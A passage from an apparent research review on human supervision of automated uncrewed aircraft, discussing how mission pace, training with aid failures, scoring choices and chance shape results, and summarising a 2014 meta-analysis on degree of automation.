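The evidence that the pace of events affected results is relatively direct, because several teams varied it within an experiment. The MAUVE groups differed only in the busier mission, and in the 2014 experiment performance declined less with task lists as workload rose. Some differences can therefore be missed if a scenario is too quiet.

However, the MAUVE group with scheduling advice did worst in the busier mission, so a faster pace does not always favour more automation. Help that requires attention is a greater burden when the operator is busier.

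Pressure may also change how carefully people check. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots who were short of time made airline-style decisions faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the information available. Operators who treat plays the same way would shorten *c* but let more misfits through, which would look like an improvement if an experiment measured only speed.

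None of the experiments in the table varied training alone, so its effect on how well people use plays or camera tools can only be inferred.

Research on a simulated life-support system suggests that the kind of practice matters as well as the amount. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two earlier experiments in which an aid gave a wrong diagnosis. In one, 21 per cent of participants followed it, and in the other, 75 per cent did. People who had never experienced a failure of the aid were more likely to accept a diagnosis without proper checks. If plays work the same way, an hour of practice without failures could prepare operators less well for a play that fits poorly than a shorter session with one failure. Fern and colleagues describe no deliberate failures in their training.

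### What the score rewarded

Reweighting the 2018 results gives a rough test of this explanation. The calculation uses the published success rates and the scoring for the 500-point mission. It assumes equal tracking, no wrong shots and no wrong answers to messages.

On these assumptions, operators with plays lead manual operators by about 14 points, mainly because they marked more civilian vehicles. Their lead would disappear if the difference between marking and missing a car were worth 1 point instead of 7, or if the difference between answering and missing a message were worth 40 points instead of 15.

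Speed could have a larger effect in the other direction. If each second saved in firing earned one point, an average engagement downtown would add 31 points to the lead, more than doubling it. The 2018 results could therefore mean that plays helped a little or a lot, depending on how urgent the targets are. Mission designers have to decide how urgent they are before interpreting the score.

Estimates of how many aircraft one person should control also depend on how performance is measured. A model described by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, which used results from simulated combat aircraft, put the best number at two to four and predicted much worse performance beyond about five. Its performance measure combined expenses such as fuel with missed targets and delays. A commander who cared mainly about missed targets might prefer a different number, even with the same operators and software.

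### Could chance explain the disagreement?

Some of the differences may be due to chance. If two teams run the same experiment and each has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, one will find it and the other will miss it 32 per cent of the time. If each has a 50 per cent chance, they will disagree half the time.

Many of the experiments, including the 2018 experiment and MAUVE, were small enough that chance could plausibly explain their different results. The follow-up by Ruff's team came closest to repeating an earlier experiment, and it did not reproduce the original result. Among the studies compared here, no play experiment has a published repeat with a much larger group, so chance cannot be ruled out as the reason those experiments disagree.

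### What the meta-analysis adds

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments from several fields in a meta-analysis, which reduces the influence of sampling error. They studied the degree of automation, which rises when software takes over later stages of a job or does more within one stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out that action.

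For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, counting a difference only if it was statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
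| Workload ratings | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to help while it worked and hurt after it failed. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures measure how consistent the direction of the effect was, so +0.51 does not mean performance improved by half. Small experiments pull the averages towards zero, because the method counts every non-significant difference as a tie.

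The two experiments in the set that clearly concerned uncrewed aircraft did not follow the main pattern. In a routing task by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff, the correlation between the amount of automation and routine performance was −0.82, the only negative value in the set. This is probably the early experiment in which participants spent extra time checking an imperfect route planner. In the other experiment, MAUVE, the correlation was zero. Neither contributed a measurement of performance after a breakdown, so the evidence that more automation makes failures worse comes from other kinds of work.

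Onnasch and her co-authors found a much stronger trade-off in six experiments where automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In this group, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, which would be worrying for plays because they select routes and camera movements. However, judging by the values for individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin.

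One of those two was the 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system. Some worked without help. Others had an aid that diagnosed faults, an aid that also recommended actions, or an aid that carried the actions out after approval. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, to an extent that depended on the degree of automation. Only the group whose aid carried out the actions had trouble returning to manual control. In the meta-analysis, the danger appeared one step earlier. Misplaced reliance on the aid occurred at every degree of automation, including those that left the operator to carry out the actions.

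Like Sheridan's scale, degree of automation does not account for the size of the task, so the meta-analysis cannot show what happens as a single command covers a larger task. Its breakdowns also differ from poor-fit events because they remove the automation, whereas an operator whose play fits badly can still use other plays and leave the remaining aircraft to the software. Operators with plays may therefore cope better than one would expect from the figure of −0.34, but they first have to notice the poor fit, which is usually harder to notice than a breakdown.

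*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, a more recent meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), reviews a field in which earlier studies also disagreed. Some found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving. This research is relevant to how people watch automation for long periods, but a driver shares control of one car with the automation and does not have to divide attention among several vehicles.

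Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because the behaviour of a complex system emerges in ways nobody can deduce beforehand. They prefer to develop design principles from observations of complex work. The two aircraft experiments that departed from the general pattern are consistent with these doubts, but both were small and could have departed from it by chance.
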